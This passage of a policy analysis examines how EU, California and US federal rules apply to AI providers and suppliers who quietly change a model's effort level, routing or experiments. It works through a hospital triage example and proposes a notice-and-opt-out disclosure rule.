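The most relevant duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or emergency triage. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically so that companies can identify risks and substantial modifications. Article 13 requires the supplier to give customers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and stop the system. None of these articles mentions effort levels or routing.

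In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and essential services, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models.

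The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Article 53 requires their developers to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limitations. Article 50's transparency duties mostly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI and to mark synthetic content. A notice that a user is talking to an AI doesn't reveal which model or effort level produced the answer. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* notes that generators on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to meet the marking duty.

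The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further, but companies sign it voluntarily and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Signatories report a model's intended behavior and its system prompt to the AI Office. The Code also lists inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, among the possible triggers for new evaluations. It provides for some independent evaluators to see a model's reasoning. Most of this information goes to the AI Office or evaluators, not to the model's users.

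California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must not make materially misleading statements about following it. If a company wrote Forethought's pledge into that framework, secretly breaking the pledge could have legal consequences.

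In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to document and monitor the systems they use, but it is voluntary and does not specifically address effort or routing settings. Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, lets companies selling language models to federal agencies meet one of its transparency requirements by disclosing material such as the system prompt.

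The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, proposed more specific terms in a March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required contractors to summarise all intermediate steps between input and output, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) reports that the draft also contained requirements on managing changes. Those requirements could have covered a lowered default setting.

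GSA published a revised clause on June 17, which Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins describe in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The clause exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). CGP, an association of government contractors, still objected in *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that the clause requires disclosure of intermediate steps, which companies building on someone else's model can't compel. A contractor that receives only summaries or empty thinking blocks would have this problem.

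| Rule | Status | What could bring a changed setting under it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | A default, routing rule or experiment that reduces stated accuracy or affects compliance | Changes with no such effect |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | A change to what companies building on the model need to know about its limits | Specific duties on effort, routing or experiments |
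| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The system prompt, or a rise in inference compute | Notice to users of lower effort, routing or experiments |
| SB 53 | In force | A substantial modification, or an effect on catastrophic risk | Most defaults, routing and experiments |
| GSA clause | Proposed in June 2026 | Disclosure of intermediate steps | Depends on the final wording |

### A hospital's lowered default

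A hospital in the EU might rank emergency patients by urgency with help from an AI tool that its supplier built on another company's model. If the supplier lowers the tool's default effort from high to low overnight to save money, the nurses will see the same screen and slightly faster answers the next morning. Any monitor that the supplier uses to read the model's reasoning may also have less evidence to work with.

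In December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to the tool. Medical-device law may restrict the change, but otherwise the hospital depends on its contract. If the contract doesn't cover settings, the supplier may not have to tell anyone about the change.

Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties for a stand-alone tool begin in December 2027. If the supplier had measured the accuracy figure in its instructions at high effort, it would then have to correct the instructions. It might also need a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. This would depend on whether the change affected compliance and whether the supplier had planned for it in the original assessment. A supplier that had tested both effort levels beforehand could probably switch between them more freely.

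The logs might not settle a dispute. Article 12 doesn't require them to include the effort level, although this kind of change would be hard to identify without it. The hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, so the record may be gone if a patient complains after eight months.

The supplier's position is weaker if the model's provider lowered the default effort level. Facchini points out that the supplier must monitor the tool throughout its life while the provider keeps control of the model, and that the Act appears to set no notice period for changes to the model. The supplier can protect itself by setting the effort level explicitly, but it can't do the same for a routing rule or an experiment on the provider's servers.

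SB 53 would probably not help even if the provider were based in California, because a somewhat worse triage tool falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. GSA's clause would matter only if the hospital bought the tool under a US government contract that included the clause.

A useful disclosure rule would require the supplier to tell the hospital before changing a setting, and to give the date, the old and new values, and any test results. The hospital would also need a right to keep the old setting for a while, since notice alone would let it object to the change but not prevent it. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, but the supplier would have to explain them afterwards.

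Applying the same rule to every product would be excessive, because a lower default in a recipe app rarely matters. But the model's provider often can't tell which customers run hospitals and which run recipe apps. It therefore makes sense to require providers to tell the companies that build on their models about all changes to defaults and routing, which takes little effort. Those companies should then be responsible for warning their own customers when the stakes are high. Providers could also let high-stakes customers opt out of experiments in advance, which would protect them without revealing who is in which group.
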